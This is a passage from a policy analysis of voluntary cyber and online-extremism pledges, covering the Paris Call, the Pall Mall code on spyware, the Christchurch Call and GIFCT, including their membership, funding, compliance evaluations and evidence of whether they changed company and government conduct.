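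Governments endorsed these guidelines, not the companies they cover. Company pledges are usually hard to enforce, but a government that buys spyware or licenses its export can refuse to deal with a company that ignores the guidelines. It is uncertain whether governments will do so. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now said that civil society had asked for mandatory "kill switches", which would let a supplier disable a tool, and for stronger checks on customers (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). The final text was a compromise. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, pointed out that governments still had no mechanism for reporting what they did under either document.

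### Spyware use by governments that signed

All European Union members and Mexico supported the Paris Call at its launch, according to Technology Record's *The Record supports The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*. Several of these countries have since become known for abusing spyware. Panagiotopoulos identifies significant abuses in Poland, Hungary and Greece, while Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* names Greece, Spain and Mexico.

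In 2019, soon after the governments signed the Paris Call, someone repeatedly hacked the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the Polish opposition's campaign for that year's parliamentary election. The hackers used Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group says it sells only to governments. Polish leaders later admitted that their state had bought it. The Paris Call's principle on elections addresses only foreign interference, so it would not have covered this case if Poland's own government was responsible.

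The principle on malicious tools is also a weak basis for complaint, because it covers only tools meant to cause harm, and governments generally say they buy spyware to fight crime and terrorism. Five years after the Paris Call's launch, the working group's blueprint took a stricter view, but only as a recommendation.

Poland, Hungary and Greece later supported the Pall Mall code. This could be a sign of reform, particularly where a new government has taken office, or an easy way to improve a country's reputation, and signing alone doesn't show which.

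Martin reports that some participants in the Pall Mall Process also accused Britain and France of double standards, saying the two countries were promoting their own spyware industries while trying to limit other states' access. Herpig (2024) argued in *The Pall Mall Process on Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* that the organisers had failed to deal properly with governments' leading role in this market.

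### Hacking back

The principle on hacking back produced much less activity. The Paris Call's website lists only one project under it, a plan by the Tech Accord to discuss what the principle means. The companies supported the ban but thought it too ambiguous for governments or businesses to apply. They worried especially about penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and find weaknesses. They planned to discuss possible definitions with civil society at the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin.

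This was a sensible place to start, since a ban needs a clear boundary. For example, a company might delete its stolen files from a server that a criminal is using. Whether that counts as defending itself or attacking someone else may depend on who owns the server, because attackers often work through other victims' computers.

Neither the website nor the 2023 blueprint attributes any new law or company policy to the principle against hacking back. Many governments had little need for a new law, because laws against unauthorised access to computers, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, already made most hacking back illegal. These governments could endorse the principle without changing anything, and most companies could comply by continuing to obey the law.

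The blueprint's preamble lists the principle among those relevant to cyber mercenaries, but none of its recommendations deals directly with hacking back. Its proposed ban on selling intrusion tools to private buyers would still make hacking back harder, because fewer companies would have the tools. The more cautious Pall Mall code only recommends that governments explore ways to define who may buy and use them.

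### Did the Paris Call shape cyber norms?

A sceptic can make a strong case that the Call changed little. The best company programmes already existed, a leading supporter failed on basic security, and several governments signed and then abused spyware. Nobody monitored compliance. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord itself found in its sixth annual report that peace and security online had continued to deteriorate, and it raised its "International Cybersecurity Thermometer", where higher is worse, by one degree to 101.

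Overall conditions in cyberspace are weak evidence about the Call's effect, however, because they might have been worse without it and many of the most dangerous attackers work for states that never signed. How individual supporters behaved after making the promise is stronger evidence.

Scholars of cyber norms tend to judge such pledges differently. Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, argued that norms develop through repeated interaction, and that the process can matter as much as the text it produces. On this view, a vague declaration can be useful if it keeps governments and companies talking until they expect certain behaviour of one another. The German Marshall Fund made a similar case in a 2021 brief, which described the Call as the best available tool for involving many kinds of organisation in governing cyberspace and for developing ideas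 for UN talks. Microsoft helped produce the brief, which is a reason for caution, though it also criticised the lack of monitoring.

Some evidence supports this more favourable view. France asked an industry coalition to lead a study of UN diplomacy, a subject on which governments had seldom wanted companies' opinions. In 2023 the Paris Peace Forum addressed the UN's working group on cybersecurity on behalf of the Call and submitted the blueprint on cyber mercenaries. Companies and civil society also helped prepare the Pall Mall documents, and businesses sent 27 of the 68 responses to the consultation on the industry guidelines.

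The influence on the UN is harder to establish because the Tech Accord's study supported changes that were already partly under way. France and its partners proposed a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity in October 2020, before the Call's working groups had begun. States had also told the UN working group to hold meetings with companies, academics and civil society before the study supported this.

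A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has since replaced the temporary UN groups and held its first substantive meeting in July 2026. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, the five-day programme included a dialogue with outside organisations. Companies and civil society thus have a recognised opportunity to speak, but states still make the decisions. The Call's supporters, among others, had campaigned for more than this.

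The favourable view of the Paris Call is right about participation, since the Call helped companies get a hearing from diplomats and its work on cyber mercenaries contributed to more detailed rules. The sceptical view is right about conduct, because the evidence that the Call made any company's products safer or restrained any government's spying is much weaker.

### Activity in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 France was working on commercial hacking tools through the Pall Mall Process. France and Britain run quarterly workshops for governments that have signed the code, and have held events in the Western Balkans, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Paulus told Panagiotopoulos that the organisers have deliberately worked with a fairly small group of governments on one problem, because earlier initiatives attracted many states but achieved little. The Paris Call, by contrast, covered nine subjects and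 had more than a thousand supporters.

The Call still exists, but there are few signs of new work under its own name. The Paris Peace Forum, its secretariat, has a page about the initiative titled *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*. In June 2026, the latest news on that page was still the American and European endorsements of 2021.

In November 2026 the French presidency reused the name "Paris Call" for a different pledge. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) concerns the most advanced AI models and promises a common framework for evaluating them and managing their risks. It lists several earlier efforts as groundwork, including the commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, but not the 2018 Paris Call.

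## Who joined, who pays and who left

The Paris Peace Forum counts some 1,200 supporters of the Paris Call, but only a small share of them took part in the working groups. One reason is that joining is easy. Anyone active in cyberspace can endorse the text, and a company can do so without changing a product, paying a fee or agreeing to report on its progress.

The Christchurch Call is open to governments and technology companies that can meet its commitments while respecting human rights and supporting a free, open and secure internet, according to Scoop's *PM Spokesperson Comment On US Joining The Christchurch Call*. GIFCT, the industry body, requires more. A company that meets its conditions on rules, appeals and reporting must also go through a human rights review and be confirmed by GIFCT, its existing members and its board.

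| Pledge and date | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, November 2018 | 51 | From about 130 to more than 200, depending on the source |
| Paris Call, latest figures | 80 | More than 700 |
| Christchurch Call, May 2019 | 17, plus the European Commission | 8 |
| Christchurch Call, May 2021 | 55 | 10 |
| Christchurch Call, May 2024 | 56 | 19 |

The latest Paris Call figures may be several years old, because the Forum publishes them beside news from 2021.

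Nearly all the governments in the Christchurch Call joined in its first two years. RNZ's *Has the Christchurch Call made any progress?* (2021) reported 55 countries, and one more had joined by May 2024. Companies joined more slowly, reaching twelve after the video-call service Zoom and the games platform Roblox signed up, according to *Zoom and Roblox join the Christchurch Call*, an announcement by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT). By May 2024 there were 19. Paul Ash, who led the drafting and now runs the Call's secretariat, gave the same totals in The Spinoff's *What does Mark Zuckerberg's big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call?* (January 2025).

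### Why the United States refused and then joined

The United States declined to endorse the Christchurch Call in May 2019. The White House said it supported the Call's overall goals but was "not currently in a position to join the endorsement". It argued that the best tool against terrorist speech was "productive speech".

The objection was based on the US First Amendment, which protects most extremist speech unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Much of the material that the Call wants companies to remove is therefore legal in the United States. Signing would not have broken American law, because the Call has no legal force and private companies may delete legal speech. But a government that publicly urges them to do so can be accused of using them to suppress speech that it may not suppress itself.

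President Biden's administration endorsed the Call in May 2021. New Zealand described this as "a formalisation" of an existing relationship, since American officials had already worked on many of the same issues and sat on GIFCT's advisory committee. The main change since the US refusal two years earlier was the new administration, as the First Amendment and the Call's commitments had stayed the same.

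The Paris Peace Forum reports that Vice President Kamala Harris announced American support for the Paris Call at an event in November 2021, where European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also announced the European Union's support. The United States had stayed out of the pledge for three years, and free speech does not easily explain why. The Paris Call deals mostly with cyberattacks, and the American delegate to the 2017 UN talks had argued for similar language on international law.

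### Absent governments and platforms

Russia, China, Iran and North Korea support neither call. The Paris Call therefore lacks the two states that the US government blamed for the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks, North Korea and Russia respectively. Their signatures might have changed little, since several supporters used spyware. But without them, the pledge is mainly a statement by governments that already agreed with one another.

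Some governments have not joined the Christchurch Call because of its human rights condition. Ardern told Axios in 2023 that the condition "does complicate, in some cases, membership", and that non-democracies and companies based there could apply the Call's standards without joining. But the organisers have not always applied the condition strictly. Jordan was one of the first supporters even though it had prosecuted journalists under its terrorism laws.

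The condition is sensible because without it an authoritarian government could use its place in the Call to justify censorship. But it also limits what the Call can do about extremist material in countries that stay outside. Israel and Lebanon are not parties either. Tech Policy Press' *Christchurch Call Signatories Must Live Up to Their Commitments to Human Rights* noted this in October 2024, when a war involving both countries was producing a great deal of violent content.

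The missing platforms are a bigger problem for the Call than the missing governments. 8chan, where the Christchurch gunman announced his attack, never joined, and neither did 4chan, Gab or Telegram. Wolbers (2024), in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, argues that stricter rules on the large platforms drove the gunman's admirers to less moderated sites such as 4chan, Gab and Parler.

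This displacement still does some good, because far fewer people use those sites than use Facebook or YouTube. But after the Buffalo attack, people hosted the video on small sites and shared links to it on large ones. Sites that win users by refusing to moderate have little to gain from signing a pledge, so pledges attract companies that are willing to moderate, or at least want to appear so.

GIFCT has had more success recruiting large platforms that were missing. It grew from four members in 2017 to 39 at the end of 2025. A record seven joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and GitHub. GIFCT estimates that its members' services together have more than five billion monthly users.

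### OpenAI and Anthropic join

OpenAI, Anthropic, Discord and the video host Vimeo joined the Christchurch Call at a summit in Paris on 10 November 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). The leaders at the summit warned that terrorists would inevitably use advanced AI as a weapon if it had no safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism was already finding about 5,000 pieces of AI-generated terrorist content a week. One concern was that extremists could use AI to alter known images and videos so that their hashes no longer matched.

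The two companies apparently joined on the same terms as everyone else. The Call had 25 commitments in both 2019 and May 2024, so the organisers do not seem to have added any for AI. Several of the original commitments fit chatbots badly. The one on livestreaming is irrelevant, and the one on uploads concerns material that people share, so it would not cover propaganda that a chatbot writes for a user who never posts it. An AI company could still publish its rules on extremist use and report how often it enforces them, but it would have to decide for itself what to count, because the Call was written for social media.

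Supporters also had "virtually no reporting requirements", according to Axios, so companies could cut their moderation teams and still take credit for signing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted that the company had "a lot to learn" about suppressing terrorist content. He also said OpenAI's most important safety strategy was to release its technology gradually and improve it along the way, which was already the company's approach before it joined.

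A company that signed could still have its AI misused, as had already happened to Microsoft. It had supported the Christchurch Call since 2019, but 4chan users were using Bing's image generator to make Nazi pictures.

The new members drew attention away from the absence of two older ones. Witton (2023) reported in *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* that Google and Meta sent nobody to the summit. Macron told the BBC this showed that "they don't want to play anymore". Both companies stayed on the list of supporters, which does not show who attends.

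Anthropic also joined GIFCT in 2025, which was more demanding than endorsing the Call because of GIFCT's entry conditions. Membership gave Anthropic access to GIFCT's incident alerts and to staff at other companies who investigate extremists. Hash matching is probably less useful to a chatbot company than to a video site.

Supporters of the Christchurch Call had settled little about AI, as a case in Canada showed. In February 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had banned a user who later carried out a deadly school shooting, and that it had not informed the authorities. The Canadian government threatened to intervene, according to The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). Canada and OpenAI both supported the Call, which includes a joint promise on cooperation with police, but the promise does not specify when a company should report a user.

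The Call was by then in talks with ThroughLine, a company that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hire to direct users in distress to crisis services. ThroughLine wanted to extend this work to users at risk of violent extremism. If it did, AI companies would have a task closer to what their products do than most of the 25 commitments are.

### From New Zealand's budget to a foundation

New Zealand's taxpayers largely funded the Christchurch Call for its first five years. A small unit of officials from the prime minister's department and the foreign ministry ran it, and France shared the cost of a part-time administrator for the civil society network.

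On the Call's fifth anniversary, in May 2024, Macron and New Zealand's new prime minister, Christopher Luxon, announced that a charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, would take over. Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* gives 30 June as the date New Zealand's public funding would end. Ardern, previously the Call's unpaid special envoy, became its patron, also unpaid. The foundation runs the secretariat, while leaders of governments, companies and civil society still set the Call's general direction.

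Some critics saw the decision as political, because Ardern's Labour Party had lost the 2023 election and Luxon led its main rival. The change of government may have hastened the move, but the search for outside money had begun under Labour. A cabinet paper of July 2023, published as DPMC's *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023), gave the officials the job of finding long-term funding. The same paper warned that layoffs at technology companies were putting pressure on resources for new initiatives. The layoffs included safety staff, and the Call was about to seek money from the same industry.

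Wolbers names Meta and Microsoft among the companies whose contributions the foundation would rely on. The foundation also has charitable funding, including two grants from the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation. Carnegie's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists a one-year grant in December 2024 to help launch the charity and a two-year grant in March 2026 to expand its work.

In the year to March 2025 the foundation received NZ$3,722,406 and spent NZ$2,253,742, according to the Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation*. It kept about NZ$1.5 million, or two-fifths of its income, which is prudent for a new charity whose donors can stop giving at any time. Its budget is very small for an organisation that coordinates 56 governments and some of the world's richest companies. The foundation's annual spending equals roughly four minutes of revenue for Meta, which took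 in about US$164 billion in 2024.

Supporters also pay for work outside the foundation. At the 2023 summit they pledged US$1.3 million in funding and technical help to study algorithms. Four supporters of the Call (Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord) founded ROOST, which develops free safety software. According to the Christchurch Call, ROOST began as a child safety project, and the Call then arranged to extend ROOST's tools to terrorist content.

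### Who pays for GIFCT and who runs it

The companies on GIFCT's Operating Board provide its budget and oversee the organisation. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have seats because they founded GIFCT. Since a 2024 rule change, the other members can elect up to two more companies for one-year terms, and they chose Discord and Twitch for 2026.

Governments are a minority on the Independent Advisory Committee, which can only advise, and its chair always comes from outside government. Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview with GIFCT's director, Naureen Chowdhury Fink, describes a changing group of governments that has included the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. According to GIFCT, the companies on the board also review and update the membership of the committee that advises them. The committee's chair, Jonathan Russell, wrote in the 2025 report that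 its members unanimously wanted "more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with the board, which suggests that they wanted more influence.

GIFCT received US$3.76 million in 2025 and spent US$3.24 million. Its largest expense was support for members, at US$1.23 million. The hash database and incident response, its best-known work, cost about US$216,000, or 7 percent of spending. This figure leaves out much of the cost of that work, because each company pays its own staff to find content and review matches.

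In 2025 GIFCT introduced compulsory membership fees to make its finances "more sustainable and equitable". Fees reduce its dependence on three companies and make it slightly harder for members to use it as free publicity. They could also deter the small platforms that most need help from joining, unless GIFCT charges them very little.

### Does company money buy commitment or control?

Wolbers welcomed the end of government funding for the Call. She argued that if New Zealand's taxpayers alone had "skin in the game", companies could enjoy the publicity and ignore their promises. Asking companies to pay, she said, would help separate those that wanted real reform from "free-loaders". She added that a publicly traded company that had invested in the Call could expect its shareholders to take an interest in the result.

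The payments to the foundation would be stronger evidence of commitment if they were larger. A payment shows commitment only if an uncommitted company would be unwilling to make it, and Meta or Microsoft could easily pay the foundation's entire budget. Wolbers acknowledges that cynics make this point, and partly supports it with an example from Meta's Oversight Board, where he used to work. Meta has provided more than US$280 million for the board, which reviews the company's content decisions, but has carried out only 71 percent of its recommendations. This suggests that a company can pay generously for advice and still choose which parts to follow.

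Others feared that funders would gain control. Campbell (2022), in *Gordon Campbell on how the Christchurch Call serves Big Tech*, suspected that companies were interested in the Call's research on algorithms for its commercial spin-offs, and he expected Google and Facebook to be among them. His example was weak because both companies were absent from the project, as was TikTok's owner, according to The Spinoff's *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*.

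Badiei was more concerned with the foundation's rules than with its donors' motives. She argued that the Call should belong to its whole community, not to a private board. She wanted governments, companies and civil society to have defined roles, and the community to be able to nominate and elect board members.

Badiei and Wolbers both compare the foundation with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names. Wolbers cites it as an example of a project that outgrew the government that started it. Badiei points out that ICANN's bylaws define each group's role and let those groups help choose the board. The US government gave up its oversight in 2016 only after the community had agreed on new ways to hold ICANN to account. The Call changed its funding first and left questions about roles, board selection and accountability for later.

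Elected seats would make it harder for the foundation to quietly avoid a subject because a donor disliked it, but donors would still have influence, since a board that offends its main funders may lose its staff. Government funding carries a similar risk. The Internet Governance Project's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN)* (2023) shows that government pressure had damaged the network's independence while public money still supported the Call.

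In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Ash told The Spinoff he was confident that Meta remained committed to the Call, and found it "assuring" that the company had not changed its policy on dangerous organisations. He was right to separate terrorist content from fact-checking, which the Call does not cover. He also conceded that the changes might encourage extremists to test the new limits. But his foundation, a charity, relies partly on Meta's money, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a foundation without Meta's funding would have been more critical.

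### X leaves GIFCT

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, GIFCT and the Christchurch Call had to work with an owner who had not made the company's promises and who soon cut the staff who carried them out.

Macron met Musk that December and announced that Twitter would stay in the Call. Ash told the NZ Herald that New Zealand's contacts at the company had said the same. He later said that the Christchurch video had appeared somewhat more often on the platform after the cuts to moderation, but that the company, which Musk renamed X, removed copies when the Call's staff pointed them out. The personal contact was useful, but it also meant that X had come to rely on a small office in Wellington to find a video that every large platform had been able to recognise for years.

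Some GIFCT members were concerned about Hamas material on X and believed that X's seat on the board undermined the group's credibility, according to the Khaleej Times, which cited The Sunday Times. X kept the seat until it left voluntarily.

X ended its GIFCT membership in 2025. GIFCT said X did so "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts", thanked it for its contributions and said it looked forward to future collaboration. X faced no penalty, but it lost the practical benefits of membership, including shared hashes and alerts during attacks. The remaining members lost a large platform that could have warned them about new material.

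Leaving GIFCT did not automatically end X's support for the Call, because the two are separate. The Call mentions GIFCT only as an example of industry cooperation, so X could say it was cooperating in some other way. The Spinoff still described X as a member of the Call in January 2025, but X's status since leaving GIFCT is unclear, and the Call has no procedure for settling it.

### Where the United States stands now

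It is also unclear whether the Trump administration considers itself bound, even politically, by either endorsement it inherited. Tech Policy Press still described the United States as a signatory of the Christchurch Call in October 2024, shortly before Donald Trump won the presidential election.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the US government to leave a long list of international bodies. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties That Are* (2026), names bodies including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity, and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promise to protect human rights online. It doesn't name the Paris Call or the Christchurch Call, but this is weak evidence of continued US support because the memorandum covers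 organisations and treaties, and the two calls are neither.

The order may still affect American involvement in this work. A government can sit on GIFCT's advisory committee only if it belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition. The United States joined the committee before it endorsed either call, but it will no longer qualify once it leaves the coalition.

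## Checking compliance, and separating the pledges' effect from the law's

The Paris Call has no compliance check, as France intended. The Christchurch Call has had a few partial checks, the most thorough of which ended in a dispute over whether to make its results public.

### The 2021 consultation

About a year and a half after the Paris summit, the governments of New Zealand and France, which founded the Christchurch Call, asked its supporters what measures they had taken so far, how well they thought the Call was working, and what further work they suggested. The two governments published the results in *Christchurch Call community consultation*.

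According to RNZ, 38 percent of respondents rated the Call's effectiveness as average. The respondents included governments, technology companies and community groups, among them the Islamic Women's Council of New Zealand. The figure is hard to use because it combines the answers of companies that had made pledges with those of groups waiting for the companies to keep them.

Barnet and Agius report in *Can violent extremist content online be eliminated* that YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and others said they had taken steps to stop their algorithms from promoting extremist content. Nobody outside the companies could tell how big those steps were. That description could fit anything from a small adjustment to a ranking formula to a complete redesign.

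ICT4Peace, an organisation that works on technology and security, welcomed the final report and singled out the crisis protocols and the reform of GIFCT as notable results. It says it helped launch GIFCT, so it had an interest in the reform, but outsiders could at least confirm that both changes had happened.

A weakness of self-reporting is that supporters choose what to mention. Public Safety Canada's *The Government of Canada's Contributions to the Christchurch Call 2022-2023*, for example, records that Canada announced funding for Tech Against Terrorism to help smaller companies find and remove extremist content, and connects that funding to the Call. But a government has little reason to list commitments it did nothing about, and a company has even less.

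The founders were also cautious about outside questions. In May 2021, a month after the consultation's results came out, 34 governments and eight companies attended the second anniversary summit, according to MFAT's *Case Study*. RNZ reported that the organisers kept journalists out and allowed the New Zealand press two questions in total.

### The advisory network evaluates ten supporters

In May 2022 CCAN, the Call's civil society network, began a more independent check. It chose ten supporters to evaluate, six governments (Australia, Canada, France, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) and four companies (Google with YouTube, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter). CCAN designed the evaluation itself and used its own modest resources. *On Christchurch Call Anniversary, a Step Closer to Eradicating Terrorism Online?*, a Just Security article by a CCAN member, describes membership as voluntary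 and unpaid.

The evaluators sent surveys to the ten supporters and checked the answers against public documents. They wanted to know how the commitments had shaped each supporter's approach to extremist content and whether supporters had consulted civil society. They wrote separate reports on the supporters they assessed.

Supporters objected after they saw the reports. The Internet Governance Project, the research group at Georgia Tech that belonged to CCAN, says the objections came from government and company staff more senior than those who had dealt with the evaluators. It says CCAN was then "strongly discouraged" from publishing. CCAN heard that some countries would refuse to work with the network again if it published, and that dealings with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". A majority of members voted against publishing.

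The Internet Governance Project left CCAN on 9 November 2023. In its statement, it blamed governments that did not want critical advice, but was harsher about other civil society groups, which it said were holding back criticism to keep their access to officials. It also credited France and New Zealand with acting in good faith. Its founder, Milton Mueller, later told Newstalk ZB that taking part had become "pointless".

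New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which housed the Call's secretariat, gave a milder account in answer to an official information request. *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports* (Crump, 2024) quotes the answer at length. The department said the reports were drafts, and confirmed that the secretariat had warned that publishing them could undermine trust among supporters. It said the vote was to publish "a fuller summary of key findings and recommendations", and came after CCAN had consulted the secretariat and some of the countries it had assessed.

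The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on whether the reports were finished. The department said selected supporters received the drafts in November 2023, but that would mean the objections, the vote and the resignation all took place within nine days. It seems more likely that some supporters had seen the reports earlier.

The department refused to release the objections because doing so could harm New Zealand's international relations. Supporters may have found real mistakes, which a pilot run by volunteers with surveys and desk research could easily contain, or they may have disliked being criticised in public. Nobody outside can tell which, because neither the reports nor the objections are available.

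Even on the department's account, the arrangement had a basic flaw, because the secretariat had to keep governments and companies engaged and was staffed by officials of New Zealand, one of the ten supporters under assessment. An evaluator in that position needs a right to publish that does not depend on the goodwill of those it evaluates. CCAN was formally independent and could have published anyway, but its members valued their access and had no other way to influence the Call.

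### What the summary found

The Christchurch Call Advisory Network's public *Christchurch Call evaluation report November 2023* (2023) is 20 pages long. Its executive summary describes the project as the network's first independent evaluation, offering a "glimpse" of the Call's influence as a body that brings governments, companies and civil society together.

CCAN wrote that it was "much harder to find evidence" that supporters had carried out their commitments "beyond declarations of intent". It added that supporters rarely identified their work as a response to the Call, which made the Call's impact difficult to measure.

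CCAN found that a supporter usually could not, or did not, show which of its actions the Call had prompted. This is a weaker criticism than saying supporters had done nothing. Several companies had plainly acted, since GIFCT's reforms and Facebook's livestreaming rule were both public. The summary also criticizes ten supporters as a group, so a reader cannot tell from it whether Microsoft had done better than Twitter, a comparison that might have embarrassed a company into improving.

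The leaders' summit on 10 November 2023, a day after the resignation took effect, endorsed work on a new process to evaluate the community against the commitments. A spokesperson for the Call told Newstalk ZB in April 2024 that the process would draw on CCAN's pilot, but there has been little sign of it since. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, Ash (2026), now chief executive of the Call's foundation, described the Call's achievements over seven years. Ash gave the crisis response protocol as one of the clearest examples and described new work on AI, but did not mention an evaluation of supporters.

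The foundation can now test products, however. Its Elevate benchmark examines how chatbots respond, over several turns, to a user who may be moving towards violence. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the foundation had tried it on 11 chatbots by November 2026. Ash says experts designed the criteria and based the scenarios on openly available intelligence. A benchmark like this can show that a chatbot handles such a user badly, whatever its maker has promised, but it does not check whether a company has published its rules, offered appeals or reported its removals, as the Call requires.

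### A check commissioned by investors

Investors had more freedom to publish than CCAN. After the attack, a group of them began pressing the social media companies to prevent a repeat. The managers of New Zealand's state pension fund, with support from two American financial firms, then paid Brainbox, a consultancy, to examine what the companies had changed. Brainbox presented its findings in *Report to the investor collaboration* (2021).

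Brainbox asked whether the changes at Facebook, Google and Twitter would prevent similar material from spreading on a similar scale, or at least reduce the risk. It concluded that the measures the companies had taken together were "likely to be very effective", though they would not stop every case. It rated GIFCT's Content Incident Protocol and hash database highest. It was not persuaded that restricting access to livestreaming would make much difference, and thought such restrictions had significant drawbacks for other users. Facebook's "one strike" rule, the most visible change any company made in the week of the summit, was a restriction of this kind.

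For the study, Brainbox worked from public documents and academic papers. It found the wider crisis response protocols, which companies and governments had rehearsed in tabletop exercises, difficult to assess from outside. It also said it was "impossible" to accurately catalogue and assess all the companies' improvements to their moderation systems. The study did not cover other platforms, the gunman's manifesto or what had caused the violence.

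Nine months later the Buffalo attack provided a test. The live broadcast ended far sooner than the one in Christchurch, but millions of people still saw the footage, partly because it was on sites Brainbox had not studied. Brainbox was right about which tools would be most useful, but probably too optimistic about how much three large companies could do alone.

Because of its own difficulties, Brainbox favoured laws that would make companies disclose comparable information and submit to audits, so that later studies would have better information. It also worried about the shared tools it had praised, because fast automated removals can be unjustified and hard to examine, and because companies or governments could abuse the system.

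### What would show that a pledge changed conduct

If a company removed terrorist videos faster in 2022 than in 2018, the improvement may have been due to the Call, the shock of the Christchurch attack, better software, nervous advertisers or a new law. To separate these causes, one can look at when the change began, what reasons the company gave, and whether companies that had not signed the Call changed in the same way.

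Timing is most useful for ruling out a pledge as the cause of a company's action. A pledge cannot have prompted an action that began before it, although it may have led the company to do more. Timing is much weaker evidence that a pledge caused a later action, because so much else happened in the same months.

A company's own explanation is more direct evidence, but companies have reasons to distort it. One that wants credit with governments may label routine work as a response to the Call. Another may describe a change as its own idea, as Facebook did with its livestreaming rule. CCAN's finding that supporters seldom mentioned the Call is therefore some evidence against its having had an effect, though an engineering team might not think to mention a diplomatic text.

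Comparing supporters with non-supporters would be the strongest evidence. Economists call the standard method "difference in differences":

effect = (change among supporters) − (change among non-supporters)

Suppose supporters' average removal time falls from 60 minutes to 20, while non-supporters' falls from 60 to 35. Supporters improve by 40 minutes, but 25 of those would probably have come without the Call, since non-supporters improve by that much. The Call could account for at most the remaining 15.

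None of the evaluations described here compares companies that signed the Call with companies that didn't, and such a comparison would be hard to do well. Only eight companies signed at first, and because they chose to sign, they may already have been improving faster than the others. GIFCT had 44 member companies in November 2026, more than twice as many as the 19 that supported the Call in May 2024 (GIFCT, 2026). Many companies therefore use tools that the Call helped to build without having made its promises, so the comparison would understate the Call's effect.

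Australia's online safety regulator questioned companies about livestreaming, and their answers allow a rough comparison between supporters of the Call and others. Telegram, which never joined, had no measures to detect terrorist livestreams, but neither did Messenger and WhatsApp, both owned by Meta, a founding supporter. A service's main use, public broadcasting or private messaging, predicted its behaviour better than whether its owner had joined.

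### Hash sharing, GIFCT and removal speed

Companies were sharing hashes well before the Christchurch attack and the Call that followed it. They widened the scope of their shared database in 2019, but the attack gave them an urgent reason to do this whether or not they signed a pledge, so the Call deserves only a small share of the credit.

The case that the Call had an effect is much stronger for GIFCT's reform. The companies announced the reform at a meeting with Ardern and Macron four months after the summit, and have explained why they did it. GIFCT's *Progress Continues for the Christchurch Call to Action* (2021) says GIFCT became an independent organisation while "institutionalizing the spirit of the Call", and that its members developed the Content Incident Protocol in line with their commitments. By then GIFCT had grown from four members to 17.

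GIFCT also reported that it had changed the protocol to respond as soon as an attacker's video appeared on a member's platform, instead of waiting for the video to spread widely. The change would have mattered in Christchurch, and it is specific enough for outsiders to check against later activations.

Even here, the companies might have expanded GIFCT and created a crisis protocol without a summit. Microsoft had suggested both soon after the attack, before New Zealand had a draft of the Call. But Microsoft was only one member, and suggesting an expansion is a much smaller step than setting up a new organisation with its own staff. Two national leaders had also endorsed the plan and would be asking about it in September. The Call probably made the reform faster and more thorough, and gave governments and civil society a formal advisory role that the companies had less reason to offer on their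 own.

Published numbers can exaggerate how often the new system was used. GIFCT said in May 2021 that it had responded to more than 140 incidents since 2019, and Just Security reported that companies had applied the crisis protocol to all of them, but RNZ and the NZ Herald said companies had used the protocols twice. The larger figure covers incidents in which members shared information to find out whether an attack had an online side, a much lower threshold than declaring an emergency.

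Removal speed is the hardest of these to explain. Twitch cut off the Buffalo gunman's livestream less than two minutes after the shooting began. Its owner, Amazon, had supported the Christchurch Call since 2019, and by then every livestreaming company knew that a slow response would damage its reputation. Several countries had also passed laws, but no law then in force required a platform to find and stop a broadcast within two minutes, so legal deadlines alone do not explain the result. Twitch's speed also depended partly on chance, because the stream had few viewers and a person or an automated system had to notice it in time.

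### Two opposite verdicts on the Call

In an analysis on the second anniversary, the NZ Herald concluded that platforms would "probably not" have done as much without the Call. Its best evidence was the crisis protocols, which had not existed in any effective form before the attack. It also cited a Facebook pilot that offered help to people who searched for white supremacist or neo-Nazi material. Between November 2019 and March 2020, Facebook counted 57,523 such searches. Users clicked on the offer 2,288 times, and 25 people began a conversation with a support group such as Life After Hate.

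The pilot had no comparison group, so it is not evidence that anyone changed course, and the figures do not link it to the Call. Its twenty-five conversations could still be very valuable if one of them prevented an attack. The Herald conceded that companies had made little progress on algorithms, where they had to research their own platforms and share the results.

Howell (2024), in *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, reached the opposite conclusion. Howell found plenty of evidence of meetings but thought the platforms had made most of the real gains. The Call promoted a tool that Google had developed for small platforms, and a firm not listed among the Call's supporters or partners had launched a transparency portal. Howell judged it "highly likely" that both would have existed without the Call.

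The portal is a fair example. Google's tool is a weaker one, because Google was a supporter and had promised to help smaller platforms. The fact that a company did the promised work itself is not evidence against its promise.

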